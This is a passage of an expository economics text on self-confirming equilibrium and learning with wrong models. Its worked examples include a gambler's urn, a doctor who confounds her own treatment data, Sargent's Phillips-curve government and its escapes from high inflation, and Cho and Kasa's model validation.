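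Fudenberg and Levine also gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. One of them, consistency, requires players to be right about what would happen if their opponents deviated. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to this theorem and proved a corrected version with a stricter form of consistency. The original conclusion still holds for games in which every player can tell who deviated, which the arbitrator cannot do.

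Players can avoid some of these mistakes by thinking about their opponents' interests. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a refinement based on this idea. If the baker knew that a price war would cost her rival more than sharing the town, she would not expect one. The doctor cannot do the same, because a drug has no interests from which to predict its success rate.

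### One learner and an urn

The doctor faces fixed, unknown probabilities instead of opponents. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) defines self-confirming equilibrium for this one-person case. The learner's action must have the highest expected payoff given her belief, and her belief must give probability one to models that predict the same distribution of observations as the true model, given the action she takes.

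An urn holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. A gambler knows that there are 90 balls in these three colours, but not how many of each. In every round she bets on a colour, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and she learns only whether she has won 1 euro. Her best bet is black, which wins half the time.

If she always bets on green, she wins 38.9% of the time, and in the long run she becomes certain that 35 balls are green and 55 are not. She never learns how the 55 divide between black and yellow. If she considers every division equally likely, she expects 27.5 of each, so green looks like the best bet. Her results agree with her belief, so she can keep betting on green forever, at a cost of about 11 cents a round. The same is true whenever she expects between 20 and 35 black balls.

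She could not keep betting on yellow this way, because she would learn that 80 balls are black or green and would have to expect at least 40 of one of them. With three colours, a bet can be self-confirming only if it wins at least a third of the time, because otherwise one of the other colours must look better.

Suppose that she starts by considering all mixes of the three colours equally likely, treating the shares as continuous. She always bets on the colour with the highest expected share, starting with green and staying with it in a tie. After s wins in n bets on green, she expects its share to be (s + 1)/(n + 3), so she stays with green as long as she has won at least a third of her bets. The chance that she stays stuck on green forever is about 15%.

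The gambler's model includes the truth as a possibility, and she uses Bayes' rule correctly. She is right about green and wrong only about bets she does not make. The botanist is wrong even about the trials she runs.

### Why patience may not be enough

A gambler who cared about later rounds would test the other colours more often. But even a patient learner can get stuck. Battigalli and Lanzani show this with a choice between a safe option that pays 2 and a risky one that pays either 3 or nothing. The learner knows that the probability of getting 3 is either 1/2 or 5/6, so the risky option is worth either 1.5 or 2.5 on average. She learns nothing while she takes the safe option, so once she finds it optimal, she will keep choosing it forever. A more patient learner needs stronger evidence before she gives up on the risky option, but she will still give up after enough bad luck at the start.

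Suppose the true probability is 5/6 and she starts by considering 1/2 and 5/6 equally likely. Each payoff of 3 multiplies her odds on 1/2 by 0.6, and each failure multiplies them by 3. If she is completely impatient and takes the risky option in a tie, she gives up once the odds exceed 1. A failure in any of her first three attempts is enough to make her give up, so she gets stuck with a probability of at least 42%.

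Now suppose she values each period's payoff at 90% of the one before. She is willing to continue when the odds are somewhat above 1, but never when they are above 10. At odds of 10, the risky option would lower her expected payoff in the current period by 0.41. Even if one attempt would reveal the true probability, the expected benefit in all later periods would also be only 0.41. Three failures at the start raise the odds to 27, so the probability that she gets stuck is at least 1 in 216. If she values each payoff at 99% of the one before, the limit is 100 and it takes five failures at the start, so the probability is at least 1 in 7,776.

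Patience also stops mattering once her belief settles. All the models she still considers possible then predict the same results for the action she is taking, so she doesn't expect to learn anything from it. She would already prefer any other action that offered a higher immediate payoff under her belief. Battigalli and Lanzani use this argument to prove that her beliefs and actions converge with probability one to a self-confirming equilibrium. They assume finitely many models, a prior that assigns positive probability to the true one, and that she is never indifferent between two optimal plans or, in the limit, between two actions.

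Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* that aversion to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities apply, also tends to stifle experimentation. A learner can expect to learn only from actions whose odds she does not yet know, and these are the actions she dislikes. She is therefore more likely to end up in what they call a "certainty trap", where she keeps taking an inferior action because she knows its odds.

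In their model, the learner works out an action's expected payoff under each possible probability model and applies a concave function φ to these payoffs before averaging them. In the example with the safe and risky options, an impatient learner without ambiguity aversion takes the risky option if she gives the bad value a probability below 50%. An impatient learner with φ(t) = −1/t takes it only if that probability is below 37.5%. A learner who judged each option by its worst possible odds would take the risky one only if she had ruled out the bad value completely.

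Battigalli and other co-authors showed in 2015 that greater ambiguity aversion increases the number of actions that can be self-confirming. The learner knows the odds of an action she has used for a long time, so alternatives with unknown odds look worse to her. The 2019 paper gives conditions under which the set of self-confirming actions stays the same. Even under those conditions, ambiguity aversion can make her more likely to end up with an inferior action.

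### Confirmed beliefs and best-fitting beliefs

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the KL divergence between the actual and the predicted observations is zero for every action the learner takes. A Berk-Nash equilibrium only requires the average divergence to be as small as her model allows. For example, Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist charges 2 in most periods and 10 in the rest. Her best-fitting line predicts average sales of 6.7 units at a price of 10, but she sells only 2. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it is not self-confirming because she charges 10 infinitely often and her average sales at that price stay below her prediction.

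Ellis and Spiegler's stable beliefs rest on the same idea of a best fit, but the choice of data follows a different rule.

| | May the model be wrong? | Must predictions match the data? | What governs the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Yes, if the error does not affect what she observes | Yes, for every action she takes | Best reply to her belief |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | Yes | No, the fit only has to be the best her model allows | Best reply to her belief |
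| Stable belief | Yes | No, the fit only has to be the best possible under θ = 0, in the studies she uses | Plausibility rule: she uses a study if its divergence is at most K |

The learning process must also be able to reach a stable belief, which neither equilibrium concept requires. For instance, the unstable balanced case in the dose example is still a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

### Checking the two experiments

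The botanist's belief meets the condition for a self-confirming equilibrium if we look only at her overall success rate. Both of her stable beliefs, 0.5 and 0.835, match the success rate in the trials she accepts. They match because a yes-or-no result has only one probability to fit, and she can always choose β to match it.

But she also sees θ in each trial. If we count θ as part of the observation m, her belief in a rate of 0.5 does not match the data, because seeds germinate far more often when θ is low. The KL divergence is zero for the pooled results but averages 0.115 per trial when we sort them by θ. If someone compared her model with the correct one on the sorted results, the odds in favour of the correct model would typically reach about 100,000 to 1 after 100 trials.

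In the experiment with normal noise, the data contradict the researcher's belief even without sorting. With c = 1 and a final threshold of 0.72, she becomes certain that an effect of 0.2 is about 0.56. She expects results with a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 1. The mean is right, but θ varies between 0 and 0.72 in the studies she uses, which adds 0.72²/12 to the variance, bringing it to about 1.04. Her belief is still the best fit, because changing β would change only the mean, which is already right.

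She would have trouble noticing this from the variance alone, since the divergence is only about 0.0005. She would need about 4,300 studies before the excess variance reached two standard errors. If she treated the noise variance as unknown, she would estimate it at 1.04, and this small discrepancy would almost disappear while the bias remained.

Sorting the studies by θ would expose the error much sooner. Results average 0.38 in the half with θ below 0.36 and 0.74 in the other half, but she expects 0.56 in both. This difference reaches two standard errors after about 125 studies.

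Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer beliefs consistent with the data. Taking θ into account makes feedback more informative, but only if θ varies. In the made-up schools from the beginning, θ was always 1, so sorting by θ would leave them in a single group, and the belief that small classes raise the pass rate by 20 points would still match all the data.

### A plausibility rule is not a best reply

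Neither the botanist nor the researcher with normal noise meets the other condition for a self-confirming equilibrium, because Ellis and Spiegler do not give them payoffs to maximize, though they do compare the divergence in the plausibility rule to a utility function. The rule would be optimal by definition if the learner received a payoff of K minus the divergence for using a study and zero for skipping it. But this payoff would depend only on θ and her beliefs, not on the study's result.

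Learners in the two equilibrium concepts also trust their models, whereas Ellis and Spiegler's researcher knows that her assumption is false and uses it anyway. Formenti describes a more cautious learner who suspects that all her models are wrong and judges each action by how badly it might do if the truth were near them. She still keeps only beliefs that match what she observes. In games between such players, some Nash equilibria are no longer self-confirming, because a player who distrusts even a correct belief may prefer a safer action.

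The plausibility rule and a best reply can lead to opposite choices. Once the botanist is certain that the germination rate is 0.5, she does not expect another trial to change her mind. If trials cost anything, her best reply would be to stop, but under the rule she accepts every trial forever. If she wanted an accurate estimate before she became certain, she would value trials with θ = 1, in which the seed is always old, because she could learn from a few dozen of them that c is near 0.1, not 1/2. Under the rule, she rejects these trials when her estimate is 0.835, and when it is 0.5 she accepts them but counts every old seed as a new one.

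## When the learner's own actions create the confounding

The researcher in Ellis and Spiegler's model chooses which studies to use but does not influence what happens in them. A learner who also decides who gets a treatment can create the confounding herself.

### A doctor who treats the mild cases

Half of a doctor's patients have mild cases, and 80% of them recover. The other half have severe cases, and 40% of them recover. Her treatment has no effect on recovery in either group. She gives it to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, perhaps because she thinks the sickest patients are too weak for it. She records who was treated and who recovered, but not how ill they were.

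| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 320 of 400 recover (80%) | 80 of 100 recover (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 100 recover (40%) | 160 of 400 recover (40%) |
| All patients | 360 of 500 recover (72%) | 240 of 500 recover (48%) |

She sees a gain of 24 points from a useless treatment. The arithmetic is the same as for class size, but here the size of the false effect depends on her own policy:

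gap = 0.4 × (share of mild cases among the treated − share of mild cases among the untreated).

If she treated every mild case and no severe ones, the gap would be 40 points. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, half of each group would be mild cases, 60% of each group would recover, and the gap would be zero.

If she treats everyone, 60% recover, but she has no untreated patients to compare them with, so her new data are consistent with any belief about what would happen without the treatment. If she compares the 60% with the 48% from her old records, she will conclude that the treatment adds 12 points. Leaving a few patients untreated may not help either. If they are all severe cases, the treatment seems to raise recovery by about 20 points, and if they are all mild cases, it seems to lower recovery by about 20 points.

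Her belief also affects whom she treats. Suppose the treatment has side effects in severe cases, which she will accept for a gain of at least 25 points. She treats all the mild cases. While she treats no severe ones, the apparent gain is 40 points, so she starts to treat them too. This adds sicker patients to the treated group and lowers its recovery rate. If she treats a share v of the severe cases, the apparent gain is 0.4/(1 + v), which falls to 25 points when v is 0.6. At that point she has no reason to treat more of them or fewer. Acting on her mistaken belief has reduced her error from 40 points to 25, but she still gives a useless treatment to 60% of the severe cases.

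### How far equilibrium limits the damage

Spiegler asks how much people can lose in this way. In his model, people choose between two actions, neither of which affects the outcome they care about. Everyone has a preferred action. Giving it up lowers their payoff by a fixed amount, so they do so only if the other action seems to raise the chance of a good outcome by enough to make up for it. Everyone learns from long-run records of others' actions and outcomes, but different people control for different variables. In equilibrium, each person chooses the best action given the effect they calculate, and the records come from people who choose in this way. The average loss is the fixed amount multiplied by the share of people who give up their preferred action. Without the equilibrium condition, this loss could be almost as large as the value of a good outcome.

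Spiegler assumes that anyone who acts on a variable other than his own taste also has records of it and controls for it. The doctor violates this assumption because she acts on severity but does not record it. Suppose instead that some doctors observe and record severity, others do neither, and all would rather not treat. The doctors who observe severity control for it, find no effect and treat nobody. The others can't vary their treatment with something they don't observe. Treatment is therefore unrelated to severity, so the confounding disappears and nobody loses anything.

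Spiegler proves that the loss is zero whenever everyone has the same preferred action and the types of people can be ranked by what they control for. This ranking requires that, of any two types, at least one controls for everything the other acts on, and that no three types form a cycle in which each has this advantage over the next. The types at the top control for every variable that anyone acts on, so they find no effect and stick to their preferred action. Their behaviour then no longer varies, so it can't mislead the types below them, and the same argument applies to each lower type in turn.

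The protection fails when people observe different variables. In Spiegler's example, a company makes a profit only if both its finances and its technology are favourable. Its executive can adopt a costly strategy that has no effect. Half of the executives have an analyst who follows finance, and the other half have one who follows technology. Each executive adopts the strategy when his analyst's report is favourable.

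Suppose there are 800 companies in which the two factors are independent and each is favourable in half of them. Of the 400 companies with favourable finances, 200 also have favourable technology, so both kinds of executive adopt the strategy and all 200 companies make a profit. In the other 200, only the 100 executives who follow finance adopt it, and no company makes a profit. An executive who controls for finance therefore sees a profit in 200 of the 300 companies that adopted the strategy and in none of the 100 that did not. The strategy appears to raise the chance of a profit by 67 percentage points, and an executive who controls for technology sees the same gain. Each group's behaviour creates the confounding that misleads the other, and both can keep behaving this way as long as the strategy costs less than two thirds of the value of a profit.

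Better information can therefore make everyone worse off. Without analysts, the second group could not vary its strategy with technology, so the first group would correctly find no effect and neither group would make a mistake.

When tastes differ, some loss is possible even with ranked types, because people act on their own tastes but have no records of other people's. Suppose that 40% of students like mathematics and will earn well whatever they study, while the other 60% dislike it and will not earn well whatever they study. Studying against one's taste reduces welfare by half the value of high earnings. If only those who like mathematics studied it, the degree would seem to guarantee high earnings, so others would choose it too, until two thirds of those who dislike it were studying it. Half of the mathematics graduates would then earn well and none of the other graduates would, so the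 apparent gain from the degree would equal the loss from studying against one's taste. With the value of high earnings set to 1, the average loss per student is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.2.

More generally, Spiegler shows that if a share γ of people prefer one of the actions, the loss is at most γ(1 − γ). This bound is 0.24 for the students and never more than 0.25. The result requires that each type control for exactly the variables it acts on, that the types can be ranked, and that the outcome depend only on taste. If the types can't be ranked, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the larger of γ and 1 − γ. If the outcome can also depend on other variables, nearly everyone may give up their preferred action without gaining anything.

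People who control for the right variables can also protect those who don't. In Spiegler's pandemic example, staying away from parties raises the chance of good health by 50 percentage points at any age, but young people are healthier and like parties more. Someone who ignores age therefore underestimates the danger of parties. Suppose 90% of the young prefer parties, 90% of the old prefer to stay at home, and going against one's preference lowers a person's payoff by 0.25.

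If 20% of people control for age and everyone else follows his taste, staying at home seems to add only 17 points, so those who like parties keep going. The people who control for age all stay at home, including the young ones, which weakens the link between youth and parties. Once they make up more than 60% of the population, staying at home seems to add more than 25 points, and everyone does it. (Spiegler's own condition omits a factor of two, which these figures restore.)

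### A government that estimates the Phillips curve

The best-known case in economics concerns the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Thomas Sargent analysed it in a 1999 book on American inflation. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture from an open online course in economics, reproduces his calculations. In the simplest version, the true curve is

U = 5 − (π − πᵉ) + v.

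U is the unemployment rate in per cent, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation the public expects, and v is random noise. Inflation equals the government's plan plus a random surprise. The surprise and v are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The public knows the plan and expects that much inflation, so the surprise is the only part of inflation that affects unemployment. Average unemployment is 5% whatever the government plans.

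The government wants to minimize the average of U² + π², so its best plan would be zero inflation. But its model leaves out the public's expectations. It believes in a fixed curve U = A + Bπ plus noise, and it estimates A and B from the data. Sargent's self-confirming equilibrium has four conditions:

1. The government's plan is the best one according to its estimated curve.
2. The public's forecast of inflation equals the plan.
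3. The true curve generates unemployment.
4. The estimated curve is the least-squares fit to the resulting data.

Suppose the government regresses unemployment on inflation. While its plan is constant, inflation varies only because of surprises, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point on average, so the estimated slope B is −1. The intercept depends on the plan. In the next table, the government starts from zero inflation, fits its curve to the data from its latest plan, then chooses a new plan.

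| Estimated curve | New plan for inflation | Unemployment the government expects | Actual average unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 5 − π | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| U = 7.5 − π | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 |
| U = 8.75 − π | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5 |
| … | … | … | … |
| U = 10 − π | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each increase in inflation disappoints the government, because the public comes to expect it and unemployment returns to 5%. The government concludes that the curve has shifted upwards and tries again. It stops being disappointed when inflation reaches 5%, where unemployment matches its expectations. It now believes that returning to zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10%, when in fact unemployment would stay at 5%.

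The omitted variable is the public's expected inflation, which affects unemployment and moves with planned inflation. While the plan stays the same, expected inflation is constant and becomes part of the intercept. The slope of −1 then correctly measures the effect of surprise inflation, but the government uses it to predict the effect of a change that everyone expects. As QuantEcon points out, the government is right about everything it observes in equilibrium. A government that knew the true curve but took the public's expectations as given would also choose 5%, so the outcome is also a Nash equilibrium.

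The result is worse if the government regresses inflation on unemployment and then inverts the line. The covariance of inflation and unemployment is −0.09, and the variance of unemployment is 0.18 because it includes both the surprises and the noise v. The slope is therefore −0.5, and inverting it gives B = −2, so the government thinks each point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. In equilibrium it estimates U = 25 − 2π and plans 10% inflation, and unemployment is again 5%.

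This second error arises because some changes in unemployment are noise unrelated to inflation. They flatten the regression of inflation on unemployment, so inverting the line exaggerates inflation's effect on unemployment. If v were always zero, both regressions would give −1. The average of U² + π², ignoring the random variation, is 25 with zero inflation, 50 in the first equilibrium and 125 in the second.

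The second equilibrium is self-confirming only in a loose sense. When inflation is one point above the plan, unemployment is one point lower on average, not two. The government could discover this by running the regression the other way on its existing data. In the first equilibrium, no regression on the data would reveal the government's mistake.

### What a fixed policy leaves undetermined

The reason is a lack of identification, as it was with class size. Allow the planned rate of inflation, a, to affect unemployment directly, for example through the public's expectations:

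U = h + Bπ + ga + noise.

Here h is a constant and g is the direct effect of the plan. Because π equals the plan a plus a surprise, the total effect of one more point of planned inflation is B + g. With unlimited data under a fixed plan, the government can learn B from the surprises and can also learn the variances of the shocks. But h and g enter the data only through the sum h + ga, so the government can't separate them.

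At 5% inflation, B is −1 and h + 5g is 10. The true values, h = 5 and g = 1, make the total effect of policy zero, while the government's assumed values, h = 10 and g = 0, make it −1. Both pairs, and every pair in between, imply exactly the same distribution of inflation and unemployment.

Many different policies can therefore be self-confirming, each supported by its own belief:

| Believed effect on U of one more point of planned inflation | Planned inflation | U it expects at zero inflation | Actual U at zero inflation |
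|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| −1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The government can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the public's expectations never responded to policy, so that planning 5% inflation would lower unemployment from 10% to 5%. A government convinced that policy has no effect would keep inflation at zero, see 10% unemployment year after year, and never learn that higher inflation would reduce it.

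### Beliefs that lead to their own correction

In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold when the policy changes, a point now known as the Lucas critique. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, distinguish two possible results of such a mistake. A false belief may lead a government to adopt a bad policy, whose results then show that the belief was wrong. Or it may keep the government from trying a good policy, so no such evidence appears.

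Their example of the first is a ruler who taxes a peasant's corn. If the peasant plants his seed, he harvests four units, of which the ruler takes one in peacetime and all four in wartime. If he eats the seed, he gets one unit and the ruler gets nothing. War is as likely as peace, so planting brings him 1.5 units on average, and he plants. An econometrician finds that revenue is one unit when taxes are low and four when they are high, and recommends high taxes at all times. The peasant then eats his seed, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler soon learns that the advice was bad.

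The second example involves two countries that compete for foreign investment. Both usually grant foreign investors a monopoly, and each then receives one unit of investment and total benefits of 3. Occasionally one country refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. An international agency that compares countries finds that those without a monopoly gain nothing, so it keeps recommending monopolies. If neither country granted one, investors would still come, and each country's benefits would be 4.

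In this case the agency sees both policies, but one country's policy affects the results in the other. The agency has data on what happens when a single country refuses, but those data poorly predict what would happen if both did. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that a self-confirming equilibrium can persist after small discoveries even if learning the whole truth would end it.

A simulation compares how quickly a learner corrects the two kinds of mistake. In it, a policymaker can keep a policy worth 0 or try a new one that yields either 1 or −1 each time. The table gives the share of time she spends on the better policy, with each period counting 50% or 90% as much as the one before, depending on the discount factor.

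| Average payoff of the new policy | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| She expects 0.2, but it is −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| She expects −0.2, but it is 0.2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| She expects 0.5, but it is −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| She expects −0.5, but it is 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An optimist tries the new policy, suffers some losses and eventually gives it up. An impatient pessimist never tries it, but a patient learner who is only mildly pessimistic does. She usually discovers quickly that the new policy is better, so she can do better than the optimist.

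Fudenberg and Levine report that Michael Woodford thinks Lucas's critique covers both kinds of mistake, while Lucas told them that his main concern was the inaccuracy of the econometric models then in use.

Sargent's government makes both mistakes in turn. As inflation rises to 5%, each new policy produces evidence against the government's belief, but the government misreads that evidence as a shift in the curve. Once inflation reaches 5%, the government gets no more evidence against its belief.

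### Escaping from high inflation

However, the government can escape temporarily if it gives recent data more weight. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, study a government that re-estimates its curve every period and gives each new observation a fixed weight, called the gain. With a gain of 0.01, an observation loses half of its influence after about 69 periods. In their simulations, inflation repeatedly stays near 5% for a while, falls rapidly to about zero and then slowly climbs back.

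An escape begins with an unlikely run of shocks in which inflation surprises and the noise in unemployment rise and fall together. The noise offsets the effect of the surprises, so unemployment hardly changes when inflation does, and the government's estimate of B moves towards zero. Inflation now seems less useful to the government, so it plans for less.

The lower plan then produces data of a kind the government has not seen before. The public expects the change, so inflation falls but average unemployment does not. If the plan itself has a variance of V over the periods that the government takes into account, its estimated slope is

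B = −0.09/(0.09 + V).

For example, suppose it has planned 5% in half of these periods and 4% in the rest. V is then 0.25, and B is only −0.26. According to the new estimate, the best plan is about 1.5%. Cutting inflation to that level increases V and moves B even closer to zero. Unusual shocks are needed only to start the process. Cho and colleagues show that, once beliefs have moved far enough from the equilibrium, new data push them, on average, further towards zero inflation.

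The confounding helps here. When planned inflation varies, the public's expectations move with inflation, so the regression no longer correctly measures the effect of a surprise. But its slope gets closer to zero, which is the true effect of planned inflation and the number the government needs.

This improvement doesn't last. Once inflation settles near zero, the plan stops varying and the government gradually forgets the period when it did. Only surprises are left in the data, so the slope returns to −1 and the government begins to raise inflation again. Cho and colleagues call the original equilibrium an "experimentation trap". The government would have to vary inflation to learn that its plans don't affect unemployment, but it would want to vary inflation only if it already suspected that they don't.

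The waiting time for an escape grows exponentially as the gain shrinks, roughly as e^(S/gain), where S measures how unlikely the necessary shocks are. In the simple model S is only about 0.0005, so at a gain of 0.01 this factor is about 1.05 and hardly delays an escape. This fits the simulations in QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, where escapes are frequent at the gains the lecture uses. If the government's regression also includes past inflation and unemployment, S is about fifty times smaller. The government can then conclude that inflation lowers unemployment in the short run but not in the long run, which is enough to make it choose low inflation.

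With a constant gain, the government's estimates never settle permanently. If it weighted all observations equally, its influence on its own estimates would fade and its belief could settle at the 5% equilibrium. The government's prior also matters. In some earlier simulations of closely related models, the government escaped once and then apparently stayed near zero inflation for good. *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* shows that the government's assumptions about how its coefficients drift change both the speed and the direction of escapes.

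### The fit to US inflation

US inflation rose in the late 1960s and 1970s and fell quickly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve. A fixed self-confirming equilibrium can't explain this, because inflation in such an equilibrium would only fluctuate around a constant level. The first attempts to fit the learning model to the data also failed. *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (Sargent, Williams and Zha, 2004) describes the results of two of them, one of them Sargent's own, as discouraging.

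Their new version fits much better. The policymaker believes that the coefficients of the Phillips curve drift over time, and she updates her estimates each month by Bayes' rule. In the earlier versions, the researchers fixed in advance how much drift she expected in each coefficient, but Sargent and colleagues estimate it from data on inflation and unemployment. They find that economic shocks in the 1970s made the Federal Reserve misjudge the trade-off and raise inflation, and that by the early 1980s its beliefs had changed enough to account for the disinflation.

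The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sargent and colleagues looked for beliefs that would justify the inflation that occurred, a method they describe as reverse engineering. When they based the policymaker's initial uncertainty and the expected drift on data from 1948 to 1959, the fit was very poor. The model also assumes that the Federal Reserve aimed for 1% unemployment. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman, doubts that its target was ever much below the natural rate, the level to which unemployment tends to return. Sargent and colleagues reply that a target closer to that rate would not change their main results.

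Other researchers also blame mistaken beliefs, but different ones. In Giorgio Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, policymakers underestimated both the natural rate and the persistence of inflation. He treats the high inflation of the 1970s as a departure from a low-inflation self-confirming equilibrium, whereas Sargent treats the low inflation that followed as the departure. Ellison and Yates (2007), in *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, use escapes to explain why inflation became less volatile as it fell. More recently, QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* applies Sargent's approach to the inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic.

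Michael Parkin and Peter Ireland argue that the government understood the economy but could not commit to low inflation, and that the natural rate of unemployment rose and later fell. In the simple model, such a government chooses an inflation rate equal to the natural rate, so if the natural rate rose from 5% to 7%, inflation would too. A government that regressed unemployment on inflation and settled into its self-confirming equilibrium would end up with the same inflation and unemployment rates. Average inflation and unemployment therefore can't show whether policymakers misunderstood the Phillips curve or understood it but couldn't commit to low inflation.

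## Whether learners notice that their model is wrong

The learners in these examples may keep their wrong models even when they have unlimited data showing that their predictions fail. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, accept that it sounds reasonable to expect such learners to give up their models, but they point to farmers, investors and companies that have made the same costly mistakes for years despite having the relevant data.

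### Errors that leave a trace

The objection works only if the data contradict the model. In the made-up schools, the learner's wrong belief fits all the test results, and the government that plans 5% inflation finds nothing wrong in its data either. More observations can't help either of them. The monopolist does have evidence against her model, because her sales at the higher price keep falling short of her predictions. The botanist has such evidence too, if she compares trials with high and low θ.

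Ellis and Spiegler's researcher with the unobserved confounder is in the botanist's position, but her evidence is weaker. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, she becomes certain that x and y have a correlation of 0.175 in every study she uses, when it actually ranges from 0.1 in the cleanest studies to 0.25 in the most confounded. The pooled data look almost exactly as she expects, but if she splits the studies at θ = 0.25, the correlation averages about 0.14 in the cleaner half and 0.21 in the more confounded half. With one pair (x, y) per study, she needs about 2,700 studies before this difference reaches two standard errors.

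Learners can also explain away evidence that their model is wrong. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019) studies someone who is certain of a false value for one quantity and learns about the others. Suppose an employee overrates his ability by one unit. His success equals his ability, plus any favouritism towards his group, plus noise. There is really no favouritism, and he gets a direct but noisy signal of it. If both kinds of noise have a variance of 1, he ends up believing that discrimination lowers his group's success by 0.5. On average, his success is then 0.5 lower than he predicts, and the signal is 0.5 higher.

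If he also has to estimate the noise, he puts both variances at 1.25 and the covariance at −0.25, when the true covariance is zero. This lowers the KL divergence from 0.25 to 0.20, because he now mistakes part of his steady disappointment for bad luck. Heidhues and colleagues prove that his belief about discrimination would be the same if he knew the true variances.

Noticing a misfit can also lead to a new mistake. Heidhues and colleagues describe an overconfident person who starts by judging everyone as an individual. He then notices that people whose fortunes rise and fall with his own do worse than he thinks they should. His overconfidence causes this misfit, but he infers that something is holding the whole group back.

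### Testing a model and replacing it

Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study a policymaker who suspects that all her models are wrong. She uses one model at a time, re-estimates it every period with a constant gain, and continually tests whether its coefficients are moving faster than gradual drift would explain. She keeps the model while the test statistic stays below a threshold. Otherwise she draws a model at random, possibly the one she has just rejected. She starts each newly drawn model with a lenient threshold, because its coefficients need time to adjust.

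This adjustment makes the test easy to pass. The learner's model determines her policy, the policy affects the data, and she re-estimates the model's coefficients until they fit those data. Every model in Cho and Kasa's analysis can reach such an equilibrium. After that, she rejects the model only if there is an unlikely run of shocks, like those that start an escape from high inflation.

As with an escape, the average wait grows exponentially as the gain shrinks, roughly like e^(V/gain), but each model has its own V, which is larger if the necessary shocks are less likely. If she draws model i with probability πᵢ after a rejection, the share of time she spends using it is approximately proportional to

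πᵢ × e^(Vᵢ/gain).

Suppose she has two models, with V = 0.05 for the first and V = 0.03 for the second. The table gives the share of time she uses the first.

| Gain | Both models equally likely to be drawn | Second model nine times as likely to be drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.005 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.002 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As the gain shrinks, the learner uses the model with the largest V almost all the time, regardless of how she draws replacements. That model may not be the true one. A wrong model can have a larger V than the true model if its coefficients return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, or if the data it generates allow her to estimate them precisely.

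Cho and Kasa apply this to the Phillips curve. A central bank considers Sargent's curve, in which inflation lowers unemployment, and a vertical curve, in which it has no effect. They simulate several strategies with the same shocks:

- A bank that uses only Sargent's curve but tests whether its slope is zero soon rejects that hypothesis, because surprise inflation does lower unemployment. Inflation follows nearly the same cycles as without the test.
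- A Bayesian bank gives each curve a prior probability of one half and averages their recommendations. It favours the vertical curve for a while, but eventually becomes convinced of Sargent's.
- A bank that tests its current model and replaces it when it fails rejects Sargent's curve during an escape. It then adopts the vertical curve, practically never goes back, and keeps inflation near zero.

The Bayesian bank goes wrong because the vertical curve is also misspecified. It leaves out surprise inflation, which accounts for half of the variance of unemployment in this example, so Sargent's curve gains about ½ ln 2, or 0.35, in log odds every period while planned inflation is steady. The vertical curve fits worse, but it is right about the effect of planned inflation. A learner who chooses between models by fit can therefore end up with the wrong causal effect even if one of her models has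 the right one.

Testing does not always lead to good policy either. In another of Cho and Kasa's examples, the bank is unsure whether to impose a Classical or a Keynesian identifying assumption, and the same procedure leads it to choose the wrong one.

### Comparing a model with a rival

A learner may more easily notice that her model is wrong if someone offers her a better one. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner who compares her model with a rival after every observation. For each model, she computes the probability of all the data so far, averaged over her prior for the model's parameters. She switches to the rival if the data's probability under it is more than α times their probability under her current model, where α is a threshold greater than 1. She chooses her actions as if she would never switch, so she does not experiment to find out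 which model is better.

Ba asks when a model can survive every possible rival, including the true model. A model survives a rival if, for some prior, the learner has a positive chance of eventually using the model forever. Ba proves that a model can survive every rival exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner who used only this model could settle into. If a model merely fits as well as possible, like the monopolist's straight line, the learner eventually abandons it for the true model.

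In one of Ba's examples, a worker chooses an effort level a of 0, 1, 2 or 3. His output is (a + 1) × 2 plus noise, where 1 is his ability and 2 is the return to effort, and his payoff is output minus a²/2. He is certain his ability is 3 and comes to believe the return is 1.

| Effort | Output he expects | Payoff he expects | Actual average output | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
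| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 8 | 3.5 |

The overconfident learner chooses an effort of 1, the only level at which his model predicts output correctly. If a colleague suggests that he is overconfident, he has no reason to switch to the rival model with the correct ability, because both models predict the same output at that effort. Regular performance reviews that depended on his ability would contradict his model at every effort level, so he would not keep it forever against a correct rival.

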